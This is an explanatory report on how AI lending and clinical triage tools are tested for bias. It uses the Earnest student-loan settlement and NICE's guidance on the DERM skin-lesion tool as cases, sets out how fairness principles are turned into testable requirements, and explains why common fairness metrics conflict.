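# Standards for testing AI decision systems for bias in finance and healthcare

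## What these standards cover and the terms they use

Banks, insurers and hospitals use software to help decide who gets a loan, what a policy costs and which patient a specialist sees first. Much of this software is now artificial intelligence (AI), which learns patterns from past cases and applies them to new ones. A decision-support tool is any software whose score, ranking or recommendation a person or organisation uses in making a decision about someone. The organisation that develops the tool or puts it on the market is its provider, and the organisation that uses it is its deployer. A lender that builds and uses its own model is both. Bias-testing standards set out how providers and deployers should check whether a tool treats groups of people differently and, in some cases, what they must do if it does.

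Finance and healthcare receive special attention partly because their decisions are hard to reverse. A patient whose cancer is diagnosed late, for example, cannot recover the lost time. People, including professionals, also often cannot see how a decision was made. Clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, as *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out, so they cannot judge how a tool performs across a population. Both fields also have a history of discrimination that is reflected in their data. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) gives the example of redlining, the US practice of denying credit to minority neighbourhoods, which left traces in old lending data that can lead a model to reject creditworthy applicants.

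### A loan decision

Earnest Operations is a US student-loan company. *Assurance of Discontinuance*, a settlement document from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, describes how the company handled applications. The description is the state's allegations, which Earnest denies.

Screening had three stages. The first two combined models with knockout rules, conditions that lead to automatic refusal. Until 30 June 2023, one such rule excluded anyone without at least a green card before any assessment of ability to repay. The last stage produced a risk score. For refinancing loans, staff at first chose the model's inputs and weights based on hypotheses about what predicts default. Until September 2017, one input was the cohort default rate, the average rate of default among borrowers from the applicant's college. According to the Attorney General's Office, its use penalised Black and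 Hispanic applicants more often than White applicants.

A lender turns a score into a decision by setting a cut-off, the score an applicant must reach for approval. Setting the cut-off is a business choice about how much risk to carry, and moving it can change the approval rates of two groups by different amounts. At Earnest, applicants with higher scores also got better interest rates.

Until 2018, underwriters, the staff who assess credit risk, could in practice override the model on approval and price, and there was no written policy for exceptions. An underwriter could give a discount to someone with a job at a top law firm even if the score indicated a higher rate, and a single adjustment could move an application above or below the cut-off. Some applicants in similar financial circumstances received different decisions.

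Applicants were either refused or offered a loan at a set price. US law entitles refused applicants to know the specific reasons, but Earnest's employees chose reasons from a drop-down menu that at various times lacked some of the model's educational inputs. Someone whose college had lowered her score might therefore have received a letter giving a different reason.

Bias can enter through the choice of inputs, the knockout rules, the weights, the cut-off or the override. It can also pass from one system to the next. The state alleged that Earnest designed a later model, at least in part, to replicate its earlier refinancing decisions. A model built that way learns any bias in the earlier decisions as if it were correct.

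### A clinical decision

In England, a family doctor who suspects skin cancer refers the patient to an urgent pathway. Some hospitals sort these referrals with DERM, a tool from Skin Analytics. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service (NHS), describes the steps in *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025). Staff photograph the lesion with a smartphone and a special lens. DERM assigns the image to one of a fixed list of lesion types, choosing the most serious if the lesion has features of several. If the label is benign, the patient leaves the urgent pathway with advice on when to seek help again. If it is cancer or pre-cancer, a dermatologist reviews the case remotely and decides what happens next.

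The system uses a cut-off that the patient never sees. The versions that two hospital trusts used in 2021 and 2022 were meant to catch at least 95% of melanomas, and a target that high leads to more false alarms.

Bias most obviously enters here through the data. One of two studies that NICE's committee relied on included nobody with black skin, and in the other only 1% of patients had black skin. The company's records showed no missed cancers among people with black or brown skin, but the committee thought the numbers were too small to be conclusive. Bias can also enter before the software runs. DERM cannot assess lesions on the palms and soles, which are more common among Black and Asian patients, so those patients more often go straight to a dermatologist.

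Human review matters here as much as it did at Earnest. In one study at two trusts, second readers overturned 40% to 50% of the discharges that DERM had proposed. The software may still have been right in some of these cases, since a cautious reader may keep a harmless lesion under review. But because readers change so many decisions, testing DERM's labels does not measure what happens to patients. People can also trust a computer too much. *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021), a report by the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC), defines automation bias as the tendency to favour a computer's suggestion and ignore contrary information, even when that information is correct.

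Because the data were limited, NICE recommended that a healthcare professional review DERM's result for every patient with black or brown skin while the company gathers more evidence. NICE last reviewed the guidance on 17 March 2026 and kept that recommendation.

### Right and wrong predictions

A tool's answer to a yes-or-no question has four possible outcomes. Suppose the question is whether a lesion is cancer. A true positive is a cancer that the tool flags, and a false negative is a cancer that it misses. A true negative is a harmless lesion that it clears, and a false positive is a harmless lesion that it flags.

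NICE reports that about 6% of urgent skin referrals turn out to be cancer. In one study under everyday conditions, DERM caught 94% of cancers and correctly cleared 73.3% of other lesions. At those rates, 1,000 referrals would include roughly 60 cancers, of which DERM would flag about 56 and miss about 4. Of the 940 patients without cancer, it would clear about 689 and flag about 251. The number of missed cancers is the least certain of these figures and could be anywhere from one to nine, given the study's margin of error.

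False negatives and false positives harm different people in different ways. A false negative can delay a diagnosis, while a false positive can lead to an anxious wait and perhaps a biopsy. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, lists seven questions to ask before trusting a tool, including who bears the harm from each kind of error. The cut-off sets the balance between the two kinds. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* examined an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, across 31,951 hospital stays. At the hospital's chosen cut-off, the alert caught 62% of the 1,049 cases and produced six false alerts for every true one. A lower cut-off would catch more cases but also produce more false alerts.

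In lending, the meanings of "false positive" and "false negative" depend on the question being asked. If the question is whether an applicant will repay, a false positive is a borrower who gets the loan and defaults, and the lender bears the loss. A false negative is an applicant who is refused but would have repaid. If the question is whether the applicant will default, the labels swap, so a test report has to state which answer counts as positive. Lenders also seldom learn which refused applicants would have repaid, because those applicants have no loan to repay.

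### Bias, fairness and discrimination

ISO/IEC define bias neutrally, as a "systematic difference in treatment of certain objects, people, or groups in comparison to others". By this definition, a classifier cannot work without bias, because sorting cases means treating them differently. Other definitions imply that bias is wrong. In 2021 the European Commission described bias as systematic errors that create unfair outcomes. *It's complicated* (2025) borrows this wording because the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, does not define the term. The neutral definition is more useful for testing, because a test can detect that a system treats groups differently, or performs better for one than for another, before anyone has decided whether the difference is wrong.

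Fairness is the further judgement that a system's treatment of people is justified. ISO/IEC describe it as treatment that respects established facts, beliefs and norms and does not result from favouritism or unjust discrimination. Because respect for norms cannot be measured directly, statistical measures of fairness can inform this judgement but cannot replace it.

Legal definitions are narrower and start from protected characteristics, which are attributes such as race, sex, age or disability on which the law forbids discrimination. In US law, disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact means that a neutral rule harms one protected group more than others without adequate justification. Direct and indirect discrimination are the rough counterparts in European law. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory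 Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) notes that US disparate treatment requires intent. European courts look instead at the grounds for a decision, which arguably brings more algorithms within the law's reach. Technical papers often blur these distinctions, and *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) criticises the habit of equating disparate treatment with any use of a protected characteristic as an input.

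There is a dispute over how far disparate impact still counts in US lending. The federal credit rule had recognised it since 1977 as the "effects test", but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the test, effective 21 July 2026 (Venable, *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026). Two civil-society groups sued over the change on 29 October, according to a press release from an organisation that represents them (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026).

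A system can have any one of these properties without another. A hospital that allocates scarce resources by patients' risk factors will give some groups more than others, and *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) uses a similar case to show that unequal treatment need not be unfair. NICE's extra review for darker skin is also a systematic difference, based openly on skin colour, but it is meant to protect those patients and is hard to call worse treatment. A system can also be unfair without group bias. If the erratic overrides at Earnest had affected every group equally, an applicant who lost out to someone with the same finances would still have a complaint, unrelated to race or sex.

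Disparate impact can occur without disparate treatment. A rule that starts mammography at 40 treats everyone the same, but *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* cites US research in which screening had to begin ten years earlier for Black patients than for White patients to achieve similar detection rates. The single starting age therefore serves Black patients less well, though whether it has a disparate impact in the legal sense would depend on the justification for using it.

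The reverse also happens. An underwriter who refuses a woman because of her sex commits disparate treatment even if the lender approves women and men at equal rates. Ferrara describes a version inside a model, which may favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another so that the effects cancel. Approval rates then come out equal although the model applies a different logic to each group. (A US court would still ask about intent.)

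A gap between groups may be neither kind of discrimination. If a lender requires enough income to cover the repayments, and no rule that produces a smaller gap would serve the same purpose, unequal approval rates can be lawful. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about European law, where a statistical disparity does not by itself establish discrimination but can require the organisation to prove that it did not discriminate.

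### Kinds of rule

People call all sorts of documents "standards", and the differences in force are large.

| Kind of rule | Who writes it | Who must follow it | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical principle | Expert groups, governments, companies | Nobody, unless an organisation commits to it | Criticism, but no legal penalty |
| Guideline | Regulators and professional or advisory bodies | Its audience should take it into account and may depart from it for good reason | The body may withdraw its approval; an unexplained departure may count against someone in a dispute |
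| Voluntary technical standard | Committees of national and international standards bodies | Organisations that choose it or accept it in a contract | Loss of a certificate or contract, if there is one |
| Harmonised standard | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | Nobody strictly; a provider may show compliance in another way | Loss of the presumption that the product meets the law |
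| Law | Legislatures, and regulators acting under their authority | Everyone within its scope | Fines, compensation, orders to change or stop |

A document's title does not reliably show which kind it is. The *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* of 2019, by an expert group that the Commission appointed, consist of seven principles, including "diversity, non-discrimination and fairness". The AI Act's preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls them non-binding. NICE's document on DERM is a guideline in the fuller sense. NICE expects professionals to take the advice fully into account but leaves them responsible for decisions about individual patients, and it may revise or withdraw the document if the company does not produce the promised evidence. The ISO/IEC report on bias describes current best practice and is voluntary.

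Harmonised standards are the kind most closely tied to law. Once the EU's Official Journal cites one, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, describe testing against such standards as the step before a provider may put the European CE mark on a high-risk product. The people who draft these standards therefore have considerable influence. Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, object that the AI Act in effect leaves difficult value judgements, including how to assess and reduce bias, to bodies with mainly technical expertise.

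Breaking a law, or settling an alleged breach, can cost a company money. The student loan lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million and change how it runs its models, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). But a binding law can still be imprecise. The AI Act's duties for the high-risk uses listed in its Annex III apply from 2 December 2027, and Grazioso and colleagues observe that the Act does not specify how to measure bias.

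### Process and outcome requirements

Whatever its legal force, a rule can govern the steps an organisation takes, which makes it a process requirement, or the results its system achieves. For example, Earnest's settlement requires the company to test its lending models for fairness every year, keep an inventory of the models with their test results, retain records of decisions for four years and set up an oversight team. The clause on annual testing does not set a maximum acceptable gap between groups.

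An outcome requirement would set a threshold, the largest disparity allowed before action is required. For instance, a health regulator might require that the share of cancers a tool misses differ by no more than two percentage points between patients with lighter and darker skin. This threshold differs from the cut-off at which the tool flags a lesion.

Process requirements are easier to enforce than outcome requirements because an inspector can ask for the paperwork. Earnest's own policy required written certification that each new lending criterion met its fair-lending rules, and the state alleged that the compliance officer never received one. Proving that kind of failure doesn't require statistics. However, a lender could meet a process requirement by testing every year and filing the results while still refusing one group at twice the rate of another. An outcome requirement can prohibit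 that, but only after someone has decided which difference to measure and how large a difference is too large.

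## From an ethical principle to a requirement that can be tested

Turning a principle into a test mostly means choosing which difference to measure and how large a difference is too large. In software engineering, a requirement states what a system must do, precisely enough for a tester to check whether it does. *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering* (Nguyen, Boufaied and de Souza Santos, 2025) defines a fairness requirement as an explicit, verifiable statement that depends on the context. "The system should be fair" is neither explicit nor verifiable, because two testers could examine the same lender, reach opposite verdicts and both claim to have applied it.

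*Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025) gives the example of a loan system that must ensure that "applicants are treated fairly regardless of their financial background". A developer cannot tell from this requirement what to measure. Taken literally, it would also stop the lender from looking at income and debts, which loan assessments are meant to examine.

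### Six parts, worked through for a loan

To be testable, a fairness requirement has to specify the decision it covers, the groups to compare, the quantity to measure, the test data, the largest disparity allowed and the consequence of failing. If it doesn't specify the test data, a provider can pick the sample on which its system does best, and if it doesn't specify the consequence, nobody has to act on the result.

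Suppose a lender offers personal loans online and has a policy that its system should be fair. The lender first has to define the decision it will test, such as whether to approve or refuse an unsecured loan of up to £10,000. It could test the model's recommendations or the final decisions, after staff have changed some of them. It chooses the final decisions because those are what applicants experience, and so accepts responsibility for its staff as well as its software. Because the test covers only approvals and refusals, the lender could pass it while charging one group higher interest rates.

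The lender then decides to compare women with men. It could have compared ethnic or age groups instead, so it is judging whose disadvantage deserves checking. Broad groups can also hide a problem. If the lender treats older women badly and younger women well, the average for all women may look normal.

The choice of quantity matters most in this example. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply. The lender checks whether each applicant's income covers the repayments, and 600 women and 750 men pass. It then approves 480 of those women and 615 of those men. Among all applicants, the approval rates are 48% for women and 61.5% for men, a gap of 13.5 percentage points. Among those who passed the affordability check, the rates are 80% and 82%, a gap of two points. Both calculations are correct, so the lender has to decide whether the difference in income is part of the problem or a good reason for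 different outcomes. It decides that it is a good reason and uses the second calculation, on the grounds that a loan someone cannot repay does that person no good.

The lender's test data is every application it decided in the past 12 months, which leaves out people who never applied because they expected a refusal. With 600 women and 750 men in the comparison, chance alone could move the measured gap by about four points in either direction. A small lender would fail for lack of data if it had to prove that the true gap was small, but would nearly always pass if a regulator had to prove that the gap was large. The lender in the example uses the measured gap without adjusting for chance, which is simple but means that chance will decide some borderline cases.

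The lender sets its limit at three percentage points. Almost every lender would fail with a limit of zero, since small gaps arise by chance, but any higher limit allows some harm. At three points, the lender could refuse 18 of the 600 women it would have approved at the men's rate and still pass.

Finally, the lender decides what to do if the model fails the test. It will stop using the model within 30 days, and staff will reconsider the refusals in the disadvantaged group. This decision involves a judgement about who bears the burden of a failure. Suspending the model may protect future applicants, but it delays loans for everyone, including the people the suspension is meant to help. Only the reconsideration can help applicants who have already been refused.

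The full requirement now reads:

> For unsecured personal loans of up to £10,000, the final approval rates of women and men who pass the affordability check must not differ by more than three percentage points. The lender calculates the rates each year from all applications decided in the previous 12 months. If the gap is larger, the lender stops using the model within 30 days, and staff reconsider the refusals in the group with the lower rate.

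A lender can fail this requirement, which was not clearly true of "the system should be fair". The requirement is still open to criticism because it does not cover race, for example, and the affordability check could itself be biased. But a critic can now name the part that is wrong and propose a different one.

### What four sets of principles specify

Statements of principle usually leave much of this work undone, as four well-known documents show. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, in 2019 and last revised it in May 2024. The World Health Organization (WHO) published *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* in 2021. The EU's expert group on AI followed its 2019 ethics guidelines with the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI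 (ALTAI, 2020), a questionnaire for organisations to use on their own systems. For finance, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued the *Principles to Promote Fairness, Ethics, Accountability and Transparency* (FEAT) in 2018.

| Part | OECD | WHO | ALTAI | FEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Any AI system | Any use of AI for health | The system under assessment | Decisions on financial products and services that use AI or data analytics |
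| Groups | None named in the fairness principle | Age, sex, income, race, ability and others | Left to the team | Any individual or group |
| Quantity measured | None | Disproportionate effects, with no measure | Left to the team, which should have a definition and a metric | Systematic disadvantage, with no measure |
| Test data | None | Diverse and complete data, but no test set | Questions about representative data | Regular review of data and models, but no test set |
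| Tolerated disparity | None | None | None | Any that the firm can justify |
| Consequence of failing | None | None tied to a bias test | None | None |

None of the four contains a number. The OECD text lists fairness with other values, including dignity, privacy and labour rights, that organisations should protect with safeguards "appropriate to the context". The closest thing to a consequence is in a separate safety principle, under which people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that risks "undue harm". The text does not define undue harm or connect it to a fairness test.

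WHO is the most specific about groups and comes close to naming a quantity to measure. It advises developers to oversample under-represented minorities where necessary so that a tool works as well for them as for other patients. A tester would still need to know whether "as well" refers to missed diagnoses, false alarms or something else.

ALTAI instead gives teams a list of questions, including whether they have chosen a definition of fairness, considered other definitions, and consulted the people affected, and whether they have a metric to test the definition. A team that answers these questions carefully will have made several of the choices in the loan example. However, the list is voluntary, so a team can answer "no" to all of them without penalty.

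FEAT is the only one of the four that sets a standard for how much disparity to tolerate, though not a numerical one. Under its first fairness principle, reprinted in the International Telecommunication Union report *Big data, machine learning, consumer protection and privacy*, firms should not systematically disadvantage individuals or groups through AI-driven decisions "unless these decisions can be justified". Under the second, firms should also be able to justify using personal attributes as inputs. A large disparity with a good justification could therefore pass where a small unjustified one fails. FEAT does not specify what counts as a good justification or who judges it.

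These gaps are largely deliberate. According to OpenGov Asia, MAS said that FEAT was not meant to be prescriptive, and Gradient Institute's *Assessing AI fairness in finance* describes the principles as aspirational. An organisation can therefore follow any of these documents sincerely and still have no test for bias.

### How organisations fill the gap

In *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019), Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena analysed 84 documents from governments, companies and other bodies and grouped their contents under eleven principles. Justice or fairness appeared in 68, second only to transparency, and no principle appeared in all 84. The documents also differed on what the principles meant and how to put them into practice.

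Researchers have since proposed many more measures. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, searched the computing literature for ways to measure the same eleven principles. They screened 1,618 papers and found 257 that proposed a total of 791 measures. Fairness accounted for 367 of these, or 46.4%. Fairness, transparency, privacy and trust together made up about 90%, leaving few measures for principles such as dignity and solidarity.

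A developer who wants to measure fairness therefore has many measures to choose from, but the literature offers little guidance on interpreting the results. Of the 791 measures, 213 (26.9%) came with an explicit criterion, and few of the papers that stated one discussed where a threshold should lie. Most of the stated criteria concerned fairness and called for parity, meaning equal results across groups. Rismani and colleagues note that because exact parity is rarely achievable, practitioners rely on their own judgement or on rules of thumb.

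The first part of a requirement is the decision, but the review also found that 87.5% of the fairness measures assessed the model or its output instead. Such measures would miss staff overrides like those at the student-loan company Earnest. The review found no case in which anyone had traced a measurement of one component to a harm that users experienced. The search covered papers published up to August 2023, so the review describes what computing researchers had proposed by then and cannot show what banks and hospitals use.

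Interviews give some idea of how development teams test for bias. For *Software Fairness Testing in Practice*, de Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 people at a large South American software company in June and July 2024. The participants worked on four projects, in sign-language translation, energy, education and facial recognition. Teams tried different skin tones, altered images and adjusted their models after user feedback, but they mostly improvised these tests. Data scientists and programmers did most of the checking, with little involvement from professional testers. Some used accuracy or precision to look for bias, and one participant said that the lack of clear metrics made bias hard to identify.

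Boufaied and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners, several of them in banking or healthcare, whose projects spanned 23 countries. They left fairness out of their recruitment messages to avoid attracting only people who already cared about it. Twelve participants reported little or no fairness evaluation, eleven relied on ordinary performance metrics, and only three used explicit fairness metrics (some participants fell into more than one category). Ten said their organisations had no official documentation of fairness requirements.

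One participant, discussing a Covid-19 dataset, said that a model was fair if its accuracy was above 80%. A model can meet that threshold and still be much less accurate for a minority of patients. For example, if it is right for 95% of a majority that makes up four-fifths of patients, and for 70% of everyone else, its overall accuracy is 90%, but its error rate is six times as high for the minority.

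Sixteen of the 26 left fairness out when they weighed a system's performance, its usability and their deadlines. One of them, a data science manager, said that fairness would get lower priority unless someone had explicitly made it a product requirement. Another, a developer, said that there had been no trade-off because there was no fairness requirement. This suggests that a written requirement can change what a team does, although neither study compared teams with and without one.

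Both samples are small and the participants volunteered, so the proportions may not hold for the industry. The studies are not fully independent, because Ronnie de Souza Santos worked on both. Neither can show how common these habits are among lenders or makers of medical software, whose regulators demand more paperwork. Their results are still consistent with the review of measures. The academic literature offers hundreds of ways to measure fairness, and most of these practitioners used none.

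### Whether principles should stay open

Brent Mittelstadt, a philosopher of technology, offered an explanation in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019). His argument rests on a comparison with medicine:

1. AI ethics has settled on principles much like those of medical ethics, so medicine's success with them is a main reason to expect them to work for AI.
2. They work in medicine because of what supports them. Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and owe duties to the patient. They also have a long professional tradition and tested ways of applying principles to cases, and they can lose their licences.
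3. AI developers have little of this support. They often work for companies that put commercial interests first, they have no common tradition or proven method for applying principles, and they face few professional sanctions.
4. Words like "fairness" are broad enough for people with conflicting views to endorse. Their disagreement comes back when someone has to build a system.
5. Agreement on principles is therefore not enough to produce ethical systems.

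The loan example supports the fourth premise, because someone who objects to the 13.5-point gap and someone who thinks only the two-point gap matters could both sign a policy saying the system should be fair. The interviews support part of the third premise, because few participants had a settled method for turning fairness into a test.

The claim about sanctions is weaker in finance and healthcare than in AI development generally. Lenders answer to regulators and courts, as Earnest's settlement shows, and clinicians keep their professional duties when they use software. But those duties fall mainly on the deployer. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool may have no access to the model and no way to correct it. Mittelstadt also leaves open the possibility that principles could work with the right support.

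Someone could accept all of this and still object to writing the six parts into the principles themselves, mainly because the right measure depends on the context. A bank regulator might sensibly begin by comparing how often a lender approves applicants from different ethnic groups. The equivalent rule would be a bad one for the skin-cancer tool DERM. It would require DERM to flag the same share of lesions on light and dark skin, although melanoma is much rarer in people with dark skin. The tool could comply only by raising more false alarms for one group or missing more cancers in the other. Nguyen and colleagues add that fairness requirements can vary even within a single field.

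Prégent and Grinbaum (2026) write in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* that an engineer can know that fairness matters without knowing how to design a fair system. They add that a measure suited to one setting may be ineffective or disproportionate in another. Their training course therefore gives participants a collection of possible measures and a checklist built on ALTAI's seven requirements, and asks them to justify their choices. In early pilots, participants struggled even to match the problems they had found to the right requirement.

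A second reason is that setting a precise requirement too early can lock in the wrong measure. The lender in the example could meet its requirement by tightening the affordability check. Fewer women would then enter the comparison, and the gap among those who remained could stay below three points while more women went without loans. Such a mistake is easier to correct in an internal policy than in a law or an international agreement. The OECD wanted a text "flexible enough to stand the test of time", and it has had to revise its principles twice, partly to account for generative AI. A numerical test written in 2019 for tools that approve or refuse people would have been poorly suited to systems that generate text.

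These are good reasons to keep an international principle general. They do not justify leaving the parts blank when a particular bank or hospital puts a system to use, because by then the context is known. They also do not settle who should fill in the parts. If a provider chooses the measure after seeing the results, it can pick one that it passes. The lender in the example would naturally report a gap of two points rather than 13.5. Fixing the six parts before the test prevents this, and publishing them lets outsiders challenge the choice.

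Singapore has taken years to move from principles to firmer expectations. After FEAT, MAS worked with the industry on a test method called Veritas. On 7 October 2026, it issued guidelines on AI risk management for all financial institutions. According to Digital Policy Alert, the parts on oversight and risk management systems apply from 7 October 2027, and those on controls over a system's life cycle apply from 7 October 2028, ten years after FEAT. Simmons & Simmons' *MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026) describes fairness as one of the life cycle controls in the draft.

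The new guidelines are also based on principles. According to Fintech News Singapore, MAS's chairman, Gan Kim Yong, said this approach helps institutions manage risks proportionately as AI evolves. MAS proposed the guidelines in November 2025 to complement FEAT, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*, so banks would still have to work out for themselves which disadvantages they can justify.

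## Measures of fairness between groups and why they conflict

The best-known measures of fairness compare a few simple rates between groups. A made-up lender is enough to show how they work. Groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants for the same loan. In group A 800 of them would repay, and in group B 500 would, so the base rates are 80% and 50%. The lender cannot know in advance who will repay. It relies on a model, with these results:

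| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 720 | 450 |
| Would repay, refused | 80 | 50 |
| Would default, approved | 80 | 50 |
| Would default, refused | 120 | 450 |
| All approved | 800 | 500 |

In each group, the lender approves 90% of the applicants who would repay, and 90% of the people it approves do repay. (A real lender could not fill in the two rows for refused applicants.)

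### Six measures applied to the same loans

In the formulas below, D = 1 means the lender approves the applicant. Y = 1 means the applicant would repay, and Y = 0 means they would default. S is the model's score and G is the applicant's group. For example, P(D=1 ∣ Y=1, G) is the approval rate among members of group G who would repay. The lender meets a measure if the rate is the same in both groups.

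| Measure | Rate that must be equal | Group A | Group B | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | P(D=1 ∣ G) | 80% | 50% | No |
| Equality of opportunity | P(D=1 ∣ Y=1, G) | 90% | 90% | Yes |
| Predictive equality | P(D=1 ∣ Y=0, G) | 40% | 10% | No |
| Equalised odds | Both P(D=1 ∣ Y=1, G) and P(D=1 ∣ Y=0, G) | 90% and 40% | 90% and 10% | No |
| Equal precision | P(Y=1 ∣ D=1, G) | 90% | 90% | Yes |
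| Calibration | P(Y=1 ∣ S=s, G) at every score s | 90% at 0.9, 40% at 0.4 | 90% at 0.9, 10% at 0.1 | Yes |

Demographic parity protects a group's access to loans by requiring equal approval rates across groups. It addresses the complaint that members of group B get credit less often, whatever the reason. The ratio of the two groups' approval rates is 0.625, well below 0.8, the warning level under the US four-fifths rule of thumb. One objection to this measure, raised in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016), is that a lender could meet it by approving applicants who are likely to repay in one group and applicants who are unlikely to repay in the other, as long as the percentages matched. This could happen without any ill will if the lender had little data on one of the groups.

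The other objection is that the measure can rule out perfect predictions. A lender that knew exactly who would repay would approve 800 people in A and 500 in B, and would fail. To pass, it would have to approve the same number in each group, by refusing people in A who would repay or lending to people in B who would default. It would then make at least 300 wrong decisions, compared with 260 for the imperfect model in the example.

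Hardt and his co-authors instead proposed equality of opportunity, which requires that applicants who would repay are approved at the same rate in both groups. An applicant who would repay but is refused has an obvious complaint if such applicants in the other group are rarely refused. The lender meets this measure.

Predictive equality compares approval rates among applicants who would default. If group A's rate is higher, it is less clear which group has grounds to complain. Someone in B might object that equally risky applicants in A got loans, while someone in A might object that the lender gave them a debt they could not repay. Equalised odds combines predictive equality with equality of opportunity, so that rejecting applicants who would repay and approving applicants who would default are each equally common in both groups.

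Equal precision, which many papers call predictive parity, requires the same share of approved borrowers to repay in each group. If 98% of approved borrowers in B repaid and only 90% in A, people in B could reasonably suspect that the lender had held them to a stricter standard. Some definitions also require equality among refused applicants. The example would fail that requirement, because 40% of the people refused in A would have repaid, compared with only 10% in B.

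Calibration concerns the score rather than the decision. Suppose the model gives 0.9 to everyone the lender approves, 0.4 to everyone it refuses in A and 0.1 to everyone it refuses in B. Each score then matches the share of people with that score who would repay, so the model is calibrated. Calibration protects anyone who relies on the score. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) point out in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that without it, a decision-maker has a reason to treat two people with the same score differently because of their group.

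The other five measures apply to decisions, so their results depend on the cut-off. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) lists changing market conditions among the reasons for moving a cut-off. A bank that moves its cut-off for this reason could pass a test one year and fail it the next with the same model.

### Treating similar applicants similarly

All six measures compare averages, and an individual can be treated badly while the averages match. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed a standard for individuals, which is that similar people should be treated similarly. For a yes-or-no decision about applicants x and y, their condition is:

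|P(D=1 ∣ x) − P(D=1 ∣ y)| ≤ d(x, y)

Here d is a distance between 0 and 1 that measures how different the two applicants are for the purpose of the loan. If d is 0.05, their chances of approval may differ by at most five percentage points. This standard suits complaints from applicants who were refused a loan when someone in the same position got one.

The difficulty is deciding who counts as similar. Dwork and her co-authors say that justifying the distance measure is one of the most challenging parts of their approach. They expected a regulator to impose the measure or a civil rights organisation to propose it, and they wanted it to be public and open to revision. They also mention credit scores as a measure lenders already use. But a lender that judged similarity by its own score would be using that score to test itself, so any bias in the score would carry over into the test.

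Even well-meaning experts may be unable to say how similar two people are. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) gives the example of three job applicants with different qualifications, where someone must decide whether the first is closer to the second or to the third, and by how much. The number of comparisons is also a problem, since the 2,000 applicants in the loan example form 1,999,000 pairs. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) notes that for large populations even writing down a suitable distance could be infeasible.

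Under a related idea, counterfactual fairness, a decision is fair if it would have been the same had the applicant belonged to the other group. To test this, a tester needs a model of how group membership affects everything else about a person. *Decomposing Discrimination* (2026) cites a 414-article review that found no study applying the idea to real credit data.

Individual fairness can also conflict with demographic parity. Dwork and her co-authors proved that their condition guarantees parity only if the two groups are close to each other under the chosen distance. Groups A and B are far apart if the distance reflects ability to repay, so the lender could reach parity only by giving similar applicants different chances. The review *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) reports that some researchers dispute whether this conflict is inevitable and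 suspect that biased data sometimes causes it.

### Why the measures conflict

The lender in the example meets equality of opportunity and equal precision but fails predictive equality. It could not have met all three at these rates, because the base rate ties them together. Let p be the base rate, TPR the share of repayers who are approved (the true positive rate), FPR the share of defaulters who are approved (the false positive rate) and PPV the precision (the positive predictive value). Then:

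FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × TPR

The formula comes from counting loans. In group A, the lender approves 720 people who will repay. At 90% precision, it approves one defaulter for every nine repayers, or 80 defaulters. That is 40% of the group's 200 defaulters. By the same steps, the lender approves 50 of group B's 500 defaulters, or 10%.

If precision and true positive rates are equal across the groups, only p/(1−p) differs between them in the formula. It is 4 in A, where four applicants would repay for each one who would default, and 1 in B, so the false positive rate must be four times as high in A. A better model could lower both false positive rates, but A's would still be four times B's unless the lender approved no defaulters.

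*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used this formula to prove that if base rates differ across groups and the tool has equal precision for each, its false positive and false negative rates cannot both be equal between them. The exception is a lender that never approves a defaulter, since both false positive rates are then zero. *Enhancing Fairness through Reweighting* (2024) calls such cases, in which some scores leave no doubt about the outcome, degenerate.

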